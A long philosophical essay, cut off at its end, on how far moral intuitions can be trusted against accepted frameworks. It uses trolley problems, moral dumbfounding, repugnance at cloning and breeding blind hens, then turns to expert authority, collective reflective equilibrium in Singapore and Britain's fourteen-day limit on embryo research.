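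The evidence for the first premise came mainly from a brain-imaging study that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2001. They scanned two groups of nine people as they responded to up to 61 short dilemmas. Some were "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, some were impersonal ones like the switch, and some had nothing to do with morality, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in regions associated with reasoning. People took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to condemn it. Singer inferred that those who approved had felt the same emotion as those who condemned the harm, but had used reasoning to overcome it.

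Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, explains that some of the personal dilemmas skewed the response times. In one, a young architect wonders whether to push his hateful boss off a building. Nearly everyone said no at once, and such quick answers lowered the average response time for people who condemned the harm. When Greene and colleagues removed cases of this kind, they found no reliable difference, and another team's reanalysis in 2009 showed that the data contradicted the prediction.

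Greene's way of sorting the dilemmas also failed. Frances Kamm had imagined five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the trolley's path. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but the tray will crush a bystander. By Greene's criteria this is as personal as pushing the man, yet Kamm thinks it permissible. Greene has since agreed that his criteria were wrong. Other evidence still connects emotion with the footbridge judgment. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with emotional deficits from brain damage tend to accept pushing the man, which suggests that emotion normally helps produce the opposite verdict. The first premise may therefore be roughly true.

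Berker's main objection is that the brain scans contribute nothing to the moral conclusion. Singer needs the third premise, a moral judgment about what matters, which a person could make without knowing which parts of anyone's brain are active. Greene began a reply in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010) and followed it with a 2014 article, where he compared automatic moral responses to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar conditions and badly in unusual ones. If he is right, we should be wary of gut reactions to new problems, such as whether to breed blind hens. But the concepts in an accepted framework may also predate the problem.

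Tersman (2007), in *Fresh Air?*, found a gap between Singer's third premise and his conclusion. Even if the age of a method of killing is morally irrelevant, some other difference between the cases may matter. Singer has explained why people believe that the acts differ, but not shown whether they do. Tersman thinks Singer can close the gap with what he calls a debunking explanation, which accounts for a piece of evidence without assuming that the claim it supports is true. After the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, his widow picked Christer Pettersson out of a line-up. She had heard that the suspect was an alcoholic, and Pettersson was the only man there who looked like one. He might still have been guilty, but the court of appeal could explain her choice without assuming that he was, and it acquitted him. Similarly, if evolution explains the footbridge judgment whether or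 not pushing is wrong, the judgment is not evidence that pushing is wrong.

But Singer's own principles can be explained in the same way. He relies on Henry Sidgwick's axiom that one person's good matters no more than another's. Tersman traces its appeal to early Christianity, which taught people in a mixed and crowded empire to extend their love beyond family and tribe. He also suggests that people may think five deaths worse than one simply because five is a bigger number. If such an explanation is enough to reject a belief, Singer must reject utilitarianism as well.

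When an intuition conflicts with an accepted framework, someone can usually produce a debunking explanation for each. Huck's sympathy for Jim might come from an evolved tendency to bond with companions. His belief that Jim is Miss Watson's property comes from a society in which slaveholders profited from teaching it. A critic who debunks only the sympathy favors the slaveholders' view before comparing the two. Debunking explanations help us choose between an intuition and a framework only when we apply them to both, and here they count more against the framework. Sympathizing with someone, unlike owning him, can also teach us about his interests. Tersman similarly argues against Singer that a person may need empathy to find out which interests are at stake.

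### People who cannot say why

An intuition may seem baseless when the person who has it can't defend it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thought this happened often, and called it moral dumbfounding. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes interviews about a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Whenever a participant mentioned inbreeding or hurt feelings, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Only 20 per cent of participants accepted the siblings' behaviour at the start of the interview, rising to 32 per cent by the end. Many of the others said they just knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt concluded that a flash of revulsion had produced their verdict.

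Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, offered a simpler explanation, that people did not believe the story. When they asked 24 students how believable its details were, the students largely accepted that the siblings would keep the secret but tended to doubt that the episode would do no harm. In a further study, the researchers steered participants into showing all the usual signs of dumbfounding, which the participants later took back. After allowing for participants' beliefs about harm and their moral standards, the researchers estimated the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

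They also criticised the original interviews for treating harm as the only possible reason to object. Participants in their earlier studies had said that relatives shouldn't sleep together whatever the consequences, or that the siblings were irresponsible. These would count as reasons under several moral theories. But the interviewers had in effect adopted a framework in which only harm counts, so people with other reasons appeared to have none.

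Other researchers think that some dumbfounding is real. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, pointed out that the original study had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and had never been directly replicated. In two of their own studies, 20 and 16 per cent of participants admitted to having no reasons. The figures rose to 32 and 24 per cent when they included participants who merely declared the act wrong. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2019), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, objected that Royzman's test was too generous, because a person may agree with a reason that a researcher offers even if her judgment never depended on it. They looked for people who also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases, found few, and concluded that dumbfounding does occur.

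Both sides may be partly right, since a reason that someone supplies later may or may not be the one that moved her. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023) also found that people can become less likely to give reasons when another task occupies their attention. A person's silence is therefore poor evidence that her judgment has no basis. Carmita Wood would have looked dumbfounded to an official who asked what injury the professor had done her. But many people with a simple prejudice would look dumbfounded too, so being unable to explain an intuition doesn't count in its favour either.

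### Repugnance at cloning

Many philosophers have kept the footbridge judgment for decades without agreeing on a principle behind it. One proposal was that pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a means. But suppose a bystander diverts the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits a large man on the loop. Most people accept diverting the trolley, although this also uses the man as a means. Berker observes that nearly every proposed principle has faced a similar counterexample. The philosophers still looking for one that works evidently trust the judgment more than any principle they have tried.

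Leon Kass made a more general case for trusting such judgments in 1997, soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep. He wanted governments to ban human cloning. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he thought, repugnance was "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully articulate. His examples included incest between a father and his consenting daughter, and eating human flesh. He argued that nobody thinks a person's horror at these things is suspect because she can't fully justify it.

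The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied in 2004 that disgust is an especially bad guide. In her view, people feel disgust at whatever reminds them that they are animals who will decay and die, and they protect themselves by attributing animality and decay to others. They have called Jews, women, gay men and members of lower castes disgusting, and have used this as a reason to subordinate them. She thinks anger is different because an angry person believes that someone has done wrong or caused harm, and other people can check whether that is true.

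Musschenga describes an experiment that supports this distrust. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". When a story contained the word, participants condemned the people in it more strongly, although the disgust had nothing to do with what those people had done. But experiments with smells have had less success, so we don't know how much stray disgust affects moral judgment outside the laboratory.

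In 1958, only 4 per cent of Americans told Gallup pollsters that they approved of marriage between black and white people. In 1965, a Virginia judge upheld the conviction of a married interracial couple, Richard and Mildred Loving, on the ground that God had placed the races on separate continents. Like Kass's repugnance at cloning, the revulsion that opponents of interracial marriage felt was strong, widespread and hard to explain, and they too believed that what they opposed was unnatural. If repugnance at cloning deserves more respect, it must be for some other reason.

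One difference might be how much of each reaction remains after we remove its mistakes. Repugnance at interracial marriage depended on false beliefs about heredity, and it served white people who benefited from keeping black people subordinate. The couples themselves, who knew most about such marriages, didn't share it. Without those beliefs and interests, none of the repugnance seems to remain for a moral principle to explain.

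Some of the repugnance at cloning disappears in the same way. People may imagine that a clone would be a copy of a person, but identical twins have the same genes and are two people. According to Musschenga, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that the reaction comes from a rule of thumb, "Do not tamper with nature", which people apply to cases it doesn't fit. Another part of the reaction is ordinary concern about harm. Scientists got only one lamb, Dolly, from 277 attempts, and nobody should take such risks with children.

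Kass also gave reasons, for example that parents who choose a child's genes treat the child as a product. These reasons deserve an answer whether or not anyone feels revulsion. In the early 1970s he had raised objections to in vitro fertilisation, which most people now accept. Kass could say that people have merely got used to it, and a change of opinion doesn't prove that the earlier opinion was wrong. Still, millions of children have now been born this way, and their lives give us evidence about whether the early fears were justified. Repugnance at cloning is a reason to look for what might be wrong with it, and to be careful in the meantime. If we keep finding nothing, it doesn't count for much more than that.

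### Changing the framework

Sometimes a framework is so wrong that adding one more concept can't repair it. For example, a new rule that slaveholders must be kind would still have left Jim the property of Miss Watson.

Michael DePaul distinguishes two ways of using reflective equilibrium. On the conservative interpretation, a person revises her judgments only to remove conflicts among them, giving up the ones she held less firmly at the start. Knight reports DePaul's remark that a machine could perhaps do this once it had her initial judgments. Huck is much surer that stealing is wrong than of anything he could say in Jim's favour, so this method would lead him to turn Jim in.

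The radical interpretation, which DePaul prefers, allows a moral conversion that overturns even a person's firmest judgments. Experiences that contain no philosophical argument may help bring about such a conversion. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. The film might correct for what his upbringing left out. Knight thinks people must seek out any available experiences that could offset their biases in this way. He rejects the political theorist Michael Walzer's claim that moral argument is simply an appeal to common meanings, because a society's common meanings may come from error, self-interest or brute strength.

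This lets people escape a bad framework, but it can also lead them into one. A young man who spends a year among violent extremists may also undergo a conversion and feel that he sees clearly for the first time. DePaul recognised that experience can corrupt a person as well as cure her naivety. Varied experiences offer some protection, though the person choosing them may have little idea what she is missing.

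Elizabeth Anderson gives other people a larger part in correcting such mistakes. In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, she argued that people with power over others tend to be biased about what they owe them, and that reflecting alone won't remove the bias. Defenders of slavery could keep answering abolitionists indefinitely with arguments and biblical texts of their own. On her account, correcting the bias also took contention, in which people pressed moral claims on others through petitions, boycotts, public testimony and revolt. Enslaved people's own part was especially important, because their demands for freedom contradicted the belief that they were content without it or incapable of it. After emancipation, people could also see how former slaves lived in freedom.

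One objection is that the wrong side can also organise boycotts and win. Anderson answers that we have more reason to trust a moral change if it comes about in a way that corrects a known bias, for example by making powerful people answer to those they had ignored. This seems right, but the correction may not go far enough. When Parliament voted to abolish slavery in 1833, it still treated the slaveholders' loss as a loss of property, granting them £20 million in compensation and giving nothing to the people they had enslaved.

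Anderson's account shows a limit of reflective equilibrium when one person does it alone. A person can try to imagine what others would demand of her, but a slaveholder who tried this would probably have imagined contented slaves. Huck did better because Jim was on the raft with him and said what he wanted. Hens can't tell anyone what they want, so anyone who doubts the accepted framework for treating them has to rely on the people who know them.

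### What experience with a practice can reveal

A poultry vet may be excellent at telling whether a hen is in pain, and farmers can check her diagnoses against what happens to their birds. Her success at diagnosis doesn't show that she is right about the ethics of breeding a blind but contented flock. Her training may even be a handicap here, if it has taught her to judge a flock by its injuries, deaths and growth.

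But she has watched far more hens than a philosopher has. She may have noticed how sighted birds use their eyes to choose companions or keep track of a rival, which a count of injuries wouldn't show. She could be responding to something important before she can put it into words, as Huck does on Arpaly's reading.

The history of the slave trade suggests that familiarity with a practice helps in judging it but is not enough. John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s. Hardly anyone in Britain knew more about the trade, but he afterwards said that he had felt no scruple about it while he was in it. He published an account of its cruelty in 1788, more than thirty years after he left the sea. By then he no longer made his living from the trade, and he had other people's objections to think about.

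We should therefore treat an insider's unease differently from her approval. If the vet finds the blind flock acceptable, she may only be repeating what her profession taught her. But if she finds it wrong although every standard she learned permits it, the framework can't have produced her verdict. Likewise, utilitarianism couldn't have produced Helen's verdict if she had said that pushing the man was wrong. The vet's unease could still be a mistake, so we should then ask what she has seen, so that an outsider can look for it too.

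### Checking the judgment about the hens

The ethicist who listed twenty judgments about animals gave up the one about blind hens because it didn't fit the rest. Whether she should have depends on how well that judgment survives closer examination. Sinnott-Armstrong held that a moral belief needs confirmation when the believer is partial, when other people disagree and there is no reason to prefer either side, when emotion clouds the believer's judgment, when the circumstances encourage illusions, or when the belief comes from an unreliable source. He thought that, as a result, we may not trust any moral intuition without confirmation, but we can also use his conditions to examine intuitions one at a time.

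She should start with the facts. If she objects only because she believes blind hens suffer more than sighted ones, evidence that adult blind hens suffer less would require her to withdraw the objection. Imagining a contented flock may not settle whether she has some other objection, because she may still be objecting to suffering that she can't quite imagine away. Participants in Royzman and colleagues' studies had similar trouble believing the stated facts of a story. She could ask herself how believable she finds the hens' contentment, as the students were asked about the siblings. If she fully accepts it and still objects, she has no factual error to correct and may keep her judgment for now.

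Self-interest doesn't explain her objection, because she doesn't sell eggs and would pay a little more for them if farmers gave hens more room. The farmer's approval might be self-interested, since a blind flock would save him the cost of a better shed. That is a reason to give his opinion less weight, but it isn't evidence that hers is correct, because a disinterested person can easily be wrong.

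Her judgment might still come from a known distortion. She may simply dislike the look of damaged eyes, in which case her objection should weaken when she imagines blind hens whose eyes look normal. She may be following Sunstein's rule against tampering with nature, but then she ought to object to breeding cattle without horns, and she doesn't. She should also avoid considering the hens right after another disturbing case, because order easily affects such judgments. She should reject her objection if it disappears under any of these changes. Otherwise she may keep it, while remembering that nobody has a complete list of distortions.

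Next she should find out whether the judgment lasts. She could read the best arguments for the breeding, visit some hens, and reconsider the judgment after a month. She can't rely on feeling that her mind is made up, because philosophers who reported stable opinions about trolley problems were as susceptible to order effects as the rest. If her verdict keeps changing, she should suspend judgment. If it stays the same, she can treat it as a fixed point, but only provisionally, because prejudices can also last a lifetime.

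Other people's reactions can give her evidence that her own persistence can't. If only people who think nature sacred share her objection, that belief probably explains it, and finding more of them who agree adds little. Agreement among a utilitarian, a devout Catholic and a farmer who stood to profit from the breeding would be stronger evidence, because they are unlikely to share the same biases. She would then have a reason to doubt a framework that can't express what they all object to. If nobody agrees with her, she should be less confident, but she need not give up the intuition, since Huck and the lone doctor would have found no agreement either.

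Finally, she needs a principle that explains more than the case of the hens. Appealing to integrity led to a conclusion about hornless cattle that she didn't accept. The complaint that the farmer should have changed the shed suggests a narrower principle: if a keeper's arrangements harm an animal, he should change them rather than the animal where he reasonably can. On this principle, breeding the blind flock is wrong even if the hens would be content, because the farmer could reduce the pecking by giving them more space. The principle also explains objections to trimming hens' beaks and to docking pigs' tails so that other pigs won't bite them. It permits breeding cattle without horns if no reasonable change in their housing would prevent the injuries. In Ashley's case, the question is whether better equipment or more help could have achieved what stopping her growth was meant to achieve.

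The principle also implies that farmers have wronged animals by breeding them over many generations to be calm in confinement, which few people believe. If the ethicist can accept this implication, or can justify treating these animals differently, she may add the principle to the framework, which can go on counting suffering as before. If she can do neither, she may keep her judgment about the hens without a principle, as many philosophers do with the footbridge case. Either way, she has no good reason to replace the framework, because an objection to one way of breeding hens doesn't show that caring about their welfare was a mistake.

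## Whose moral judgments should inform public policy

The ethicist may keep her judgment that breeding blind hens is wrong, but a law against it would also bind farmers who disagree. No matter how carefully she has tested her judgment, she needs a further reason to make other people follow it.

### Being right and having the right to decide

Even if a panel of moral experts is more likely than the rest of us to judge correctly whether farmers may breed blind hens, it might not follow that the panel should make the law.

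1. The panel is more likely than anyone else to be right about the hens.
2. Whoever is most likely to be right about a question should decide it for everyone.
3. So the panel should decide whether farmers may breed blind hens.

The second premise is false as it stands. A surgeon may know better than her patient whether he should have an operation, but she has no right to operate if he refuses. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and answers the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He thinks that power over others must be justified on grounds that all reasonable points of view could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who judges moral questions well. This makes the credentials problem harder, because identifying the experts is not enough if the people who must obey them have good reason to doubt their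 expertise.

Joseph Raz came closer to defending the second premise. He argued that an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. A food safety agency passes this test because most of us can't check our own milk for bacteria. A moral panel could pass it too if it were reliable enough. But Raz also thought that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Nobody has a good measure of moral reliability, so we could rarely show that a panel passes the test on a disputed question.

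Authority doesn't make someone a moral expert either. Parliament had the legal power to compensate slaveholders in 1833, but its vote is hardly evidence that the country owed them anything. Anyone who uses laws or official guidelines as starting points for reflective equilibrium should therefore ask how good the moral judgment of the people who wrote them was, as well as whether they had the right to decide.

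### What ethics commissions do

Governments often ask commissions for moral advice. In 1974, the US Congress set up a commission on research with human subjects, which sat for four years and wrote several influential reports. In Britain, a standing committee advises ministers on animal experiments. The law doesn't require it to include a philosopher, though one usually sits on it. When Yarden Niv and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan surveyed philosophers in 2021, about a third said they had advised a body of this kind.

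These commissions can't make law. They find out what a new technique involves, hear from the people it affects, and give reasons for their recommendations, which ministers may accept, change or ignore. The ethics committees of hospitals and universities have more power, since they can stop a study. A researcher must obey such a committee even if she is a better moral judge than any of its members, just as a builder must obey an inspector who knows less about concrete than he does. In both cases, the power comes from the law and the institution's rules rather than from expertise, though the committee members' knowledge of medicine, law and earlier decisions is a good reason to consult them.

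Members of a commission also bargain over its report, and someone who wants a strict rule may sign a weaker one to avoid a split. This is often sensible politics, but twelve signatures may therefore be much weaker evidence than twelve independent judgments.

Simana (2023), in *Malleable Morality*, raises a different doubt about official experts. Simana argues that the moral judgments of the bioethicists and philosophers who advise governments may come mainly from intuitions, rather than from deliberate reasoning as governments commonly assume. These intuitions respond to the social setting, often without the experts noticing. For example, a philosopher might come to favour a kind of research more after a year of meetings with scientists she likes, and sincerely give other reasons for her change of mind.

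The experiments on order and wording give this argument some support, because philosophers' verdicts changed with factors few of them would have cited as reasons. But those experiments changed how the cases were presented, not who the philosophers were with, so they don't show how much a committee's atmosphere matters. Its influence could also be good, since a philosopher who changes her mind after meeting patients may have learned something about their lives. A commission could find out how much its members influence one another by asking each to write down a verdict before the first meeting and again at the end, with reasons for any change.

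### Interviews that changed a theory

Some philosophers have consulted the public before finishing their theories. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit wanted to help governments decide which disadvantages to tackle first. For *Disadvantage* (2007), they started from Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities, things everyone should be able to do or be, such as having good health and living a life of normal length. They interviewed about a hundred people in England and Israel, including disadvantaged people and those who worked with them, and invited them to criticise and add to the list.

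The interviews led to additions to the theory, one of which was being able to do good to others. A person who lives on benefits or depends on carers may suffer from never being able to give anything back, and a government that only asks what she lacks could miss this. Another was being able to communicate in the local language, which matters a great deal to immigrants.

Open interviews let people describe experiences that a survey's fixed options may leave out. Carmita Wood, for example, could have told an interviewer in 1975 what the professor did, even though a survey would not have listed sexual harassment as an option. Still, Wolff and de-Shalit chose whom to interview and decided which suggestions to adopt, and their hundred interviewees were not a representative sample of either country.

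De-Shalit later defended a similar approach under the name "public reflective equilibrium". In Mintz-Woo's illustration, a philosopher asks people on a bus what they think about immigration, then builds a theory from their judgments and arguments as well as her own. Mintz-Woo objects that social scientists are better than philosophers at collecting opinions. He also worries that the philosopher may drop a view because the speaker put it badly. This worry is serious because people with an intuition that the accepted framework can't express will often put it badly.

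### Collective reflective equilibrium

Another approach uses much larger samples and aims directly at policy. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) want policymakers to avoid both simply following the majority, which may enact its prejudices, and relying only on moral theory. Policymakers who rely only on theory have to choose among theories that disagree. Because these theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, Savulescu and colleagues warn that this would replace the tyranny of the majority with a "tyranny of the unusual few".

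| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Surveys, interviews or citizens' juries record what people think about particular cases. | Researchers write the questions and the public answers them. |
| Screening | Researchers try to remove the effects of wording, order, mood and misunderstanding, and check that the sample represents the population. | Researchers |
| Comparing | Deliberators test the remaining judgments against ethical theories, principles and professional guidelines. | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and some members of the public |
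| Recommending | They propose a policy that fits both widespread judgments and several theories. | The same group |
| Deciding | The policy goes through the ordinary democratic process. | Voters and their representatives |

Savulescu and colleagues accept that few survey respondents come close to Rawls's competent judge, and they want the deliberators to meet that standard instead. In 1951, Rawls used competent judges' own verdicts as the data, whereas in this proposal the judges work on other people's verdicts.

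The deliberators ask how many of the competing moral theories support a common judgment. They aren't trying to find the correct theory, so they don't revise utilitarianism when a survey contradicts it, as Anna revised her principle about promises to fit a judgment. If a judgment conflicts with most reasonable theories, they set it aside however popular it is. If it is popular and several theories support it, there is a strong case for letting it shape policy. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready procedure for a popular judgment that fits some theories and conflicts with others. They suggest giving more weight to the theories that better reflect the public's views. But many controversial policies fall into this group, so the method gives the least guidance on the policies governments most need help with.

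In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu illustrates the method with a rescue. A storm is coming, and the coastguard can reach only one of two lifeboats, one with a single sailor aboard and the other with five. John Taurek argued that the coastguard should toss a coin to give each sailor an equal chance. In a survey by Savulescu and others, only 2 of 109 people chose to toss a coin when they could save either one person or five. Utilitarianism also favours saving the five. Savulescu argues that contractualism does too, since it holds that the right policy is the one people would choose without knowing which sailor they would be.

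Utilitarianism and contractualism both support the public's answer, but they are less independent than they seem. Suppose I am equally likely to be any of the six sailors. If the coastguard goes south, my chance of survival is 5/6. If she tosses a coin, she will save three people on average, so my chance is 3/6. My chance always equals the average number of survivors divided by six, so the option that saves the most people on average also gives me the best chance. On this version of contractualism, the agreement with utilitarianism follows from arithmetic, so it adds no independent support for the public's answer.

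In Rawls's own version, people choosing the principles of a just society would not rely on such probabilities and would protect whoever ended up worst off. If we apply that rule to the sailors' chances of survival, it favours tossing the coin, because going south leaves the lone sailor with no chance. Rawls didn't intend the rule for lifeboats, and Savulescu says he is using a simplified version of Rawls's view. But whether the theories agree in this case still depends on which version of contractualism an expert uses.

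### Who does the screening

The screening step gives experts a less visible influence. Some of it is harmless, because a researcher can find out that people's answers depend on the order of the questions without taking a moral position. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, for example, found this effect among philosophers.

Other parts of the screening require moral judgment. In surveys about scarce treatment, members of the public consistently preferred to save people without disabilities, even when the disability was mild. Savulescu and colleagues observe that someone who regards disability as a mere difference would call this preference a prejudice, and might remove it before deliberation begins. Someone who thinks a disability makes a life go worse might keep the preference for discussion. Savulescu and colleagues reasonably ask for better evidence, since doctors and the public are poor at predicting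 how happy they would be with a disability. But evidence about happiness can't settle whether a less happy person has a weaker claim to treatment.

They also suggest using what people do to correct what they say. In one survey, fewer than 45 per cent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome, while over 90 per cent of women who received the diagnosis did so. But the two figures may describe different groups, because women who would continue the pregnancy have less reason to seek a diagnosis. Even if the same women had changed their minds, we couldn't assume that their behaviour revealed their moral judgment, since people can do what they sincerely think is wrong, as an ethics professor who eats meat might.

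The National University of Singapore's project page *Collective Reflective Equilibrium and Algorithmic Bioethics in Medical Ethics* describes a stricter filter. It lists public values that researchers have screened for prejudice, inconsistency and "alignment with fundamental theories, principles and concepts". If the screen removes whatever doesn't align with existing theories, the later comparison with those theories is bound to show agreement. The objection to breeding contented blind hens could be removed at this stage simply because no major theory accounts for it.

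Experts therefore regain a privileged role, although their own verdicts about cases are no longer the starting material. I don't think this is a reason to abandon screening, since policy shouldn't depend on the order of questions in a questionnaire. Researchers could separate tests of reliability from moral objections, publish every judgment they set aside with their reason, and ask some of the people who made the judgment whether the reason is fair.

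In practice, people may propose policies without adjusting theories and public values to fit each other. Savulescu and Dominic Wilkinson proposed a procedure for rationing ventilators in the Covid-19 pandemic. Its compulsory first step favours patients whose chance of survival would rise most with a ventilator and who would need it for the shortest time. If ten patients have an 80 per cent chance with treatment and ten others a 20 per cent chance, and all of them would die without it, treating the first group saves about eight people instead of two. Savulescu reports that they chose this step because saving the greatest number was popular and seemed the least controversial value, and that they did not try to make theories and public values coherent with each other. He also writes that it is not yet clear how to decide whether a theory or an intuition should give way when they conflict.

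In *Eliciting normative judgments for ethically and politically legitimate policy-making*, Tsiakiri, Yeo and Savulescu compare the collective method with referendums, which they criticise for producing coarse results that miss people's reasons. Ministers might learn from a referendum on ventilators that voters reject an age limit, but not whether voters would accept one for patients over ninety. But a referendum lets people take part in the decision. Survey respondents only supply information, and if officials override them, the officials can't claim that the respondents authorised the result.

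### Agreement for different reasons

Savulescu and colleagues claim that a policy supported by several theories has what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Rawls developed this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993) to explain how a free society could be stable when its citizens disagree about religion and morality. In an overlapping consensus, people with different outlooks accept the same political principles for their own moral reasons. A Catholic may support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless people choose it, while an atheist may support it because he values independence of mind.

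Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which people keep only while they are too weak to win. If the Catholic tolerated other religions only until her own had a majority, religious freedom would be insecure. He also limited the consensus to reasonable outlooks, whose followers are willing to offer others fair terms. This also screens people, but by their willingness to live with others as equals rather than by whether their intuitions match a theory.

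Agreement among theories doesn't guarantee this sort of consensus. Hardly any citizens are Kantians or contractualists, and a devout Muslim gains no reason to accept a policy from learning that two philosophical theories support it. Savulescu and colleagues recognise part of the problem and consider using principles widespread in the population, but they favour the theories that moral philosophers take seriously, because popular principles may be pernicious. This may make the policy easier to defend to philosophers, but it weakens the claim that citizens could all accept it for their own reasons.

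### Singapore's programmes

Singapore is now trying the collective method on a national scale. According to the National University of Singapore (2026), CREST-SG (Collective Reflective Equilibrium for Science Translation – Singapore) covers healthy longevity, precision medicine, pandemics and artificial intelligence, with lawyers working across all four. Savulescu leads it with Sumytra Menon. In June, Bauer (2026) posted a notice, *Job*, on a philosophy blog for a researcher to design and analyse the project's surveys, starting on 1 October 2026, so it is too early to judge the project by its effect on policy.

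The National University of Singapore's *CREPSING* page describes a related five-year study of genetic technologies, which began in November 2024 with about 3.9 million dollars from the education ministry. One of its questions is who should tell a patient's relatives about an inherited risk, as in the case of the doctor and the sister. The researchers plan to combine surveys and interviews with advisory panels of patients and other members of the public, who could raise considerations that a questionnaire leaves out.

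The National University of Singapore's *Summary for PPIE Panel* (2024), which invites people to join those panels, lists six values for them to balance: public benefit, cost, privacy, fairness, safety and responsibility. It also says the researchers want more patients to tell their relatives and more relatives to take tests, and will address the ethical questions to encourage this. These may be good aims, since early treatment can save lives. But a panel that starts from them will find it easier to discuss how to persuade the sister to take a test than whether anyone should. Someone who thinks families should be able to live without this knowledge could describe that view as a matter of privacy, though that may not be quite what they mean.

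The summary reports that, in earlier, smaller studies, Singaporeans cared more about public benefit, fairness and accountability than about privacy and individual choice, and it treats this as a reason for Singapore to have its own guidelines. These findings could justify a policy that people in Singapore will accept and recognise as theirs, but they can't by themselves show that a patient's privacy matters less there than in Sweden, just as Gallup's 1958 poll didn't show that interracial marriage was wrong in America.

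### The fourteen-day limit on embryo research

British law on embryo research shows how experts and the public can both contribute without either having the last word on what is right. After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation in 1978, the government appointed a committee of sixteen people, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a theologian and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren. In 1984, a majority recommended allowing licensed research on human embryos in the laboratory for up to fourteen days after fertilisation.

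Scientists supplied the facts behind the number. At about fourteen or fifteen days, the primitive streak appears, a line of cells from which the body begins to form. Until then, an embryo can still split into twins and has no trace of a nervous system. But these facts did not determine where to draw the line. The British Medical Association favoured fourteen days, while the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested seventeen, when the nervous system starts to develop. Other organisations wanted research to stop when an embryo would normally have finished implanting in the womb, or before implantation would have begun.

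Warnock contributed partly by changing the question. People had asked when human life begins or when an embryo becomes a person, but the committee saw no prospect of agreement on that, so its report asked how it is right to treat an embryo. She also wanted the limit on embryo research to be a fixed number of days, because anyone can count days, whereas scientists might argue about when an embryo could feel something. None of this required her to be better than other people at judging whether embryo research is wrong.

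Warnock found that most members of the public and organisations that gave evidence wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", though they disagreed about nearly everything else. Many objected to embryo research because they felt it was wrong to treat a human embryo as ordinary laboratory material. This objection can't be explained in terms of harm or consent, since an embryo without a nervous system can't suffer and the couple who donated it have agreed to its use.

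The committee held that the human embryo has a special status and should have some protection in law, rather than dismissing this feeling as a mistake about biology or allowing it to stop the research. Like Rutgers and Heeger's appeal to integrity, this adds a concept to a framework that couldn't account for the objection. It also has a similar weakness, because the report didn't fully explain what gives an embryo this status, or why the status permits fourteen days of research and then forbids it. Three members rejected all research because an embryo has the potential to become a person. Four more opposed creating embryos specially for research.

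The committee had no power to settle the matter. In February 1985, members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. After five years of campaigning by scientists, patients and religious groups, they voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. The resulting Act made it a crime to keep an embryo in the laboratory beyond fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak, not counting any time it spends frozen.

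This falls short of an overlapping consensus. Some people could accept the limit for their own moral reasons, such as a belief that an embryo's status grows as it develops. But those who believed that the research killed human beings were simply outvoted. The limit also went untested in practice for decades, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long. In 2016, teams in Britain and the United States grew embryos for twelve or thirteen days and stopped because of the rule.

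Scientists have asked for a longer limit on embryo research because they have few embryos to study from between two and four weeks, when the heart starts to beat and the brain and spinal cord begin to form. After about four weeks, they can use tissue from terminated pregnancies. In November 2024, Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, decided to recommend a limit of twenty-eight days, which only Parliament can introduce.

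The public also had some part in this debate. In 2023, the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a group of scientists who study early development, published the results of a dialogue with about seventy members of the public. Many participants were open to a longer limit if the research might help explain miscarriages or improve fertility treatment, and they wanted strict regulation. They had time to ask questions and think, so their views are closer to considered judgments than most survey answers. But the organisation that commissioned the dialogue had an interest in the outcome, and seventy people can't consent on behalf of everyone else.

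If the primitive streak was supposed to mark the point at which embryo research becomes wrong, critics can fairly object that a limit which moves as soon as scientists reach it was never a moral limit. The objection is unfair if Parliament in 1990 was weighing the embryo's status against the benefits of research, because the likely benefits of studying the third and fourth weeks have grown since then. Defenders of a twenty-eight-day limit therefore need to say what the embryo's special status was meant to protect, and why a longer limit would still protect it.

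### Showing people the costs

Mintz-Woo has proposed a role for philosophers that suits this sort of question and requires only weak expertise. Unlike Baderin, who wants philosophers to test their principles on the public's judgments, Mintz-Woo wants them to work out what each theory implies and explain it to the public, who then compare whole packages of theories and consequences. He calls this "public final reflective equilibrium" because the public's values enter at the end.

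In the embryo debate, a philosopher could explain what several common views commit people to.

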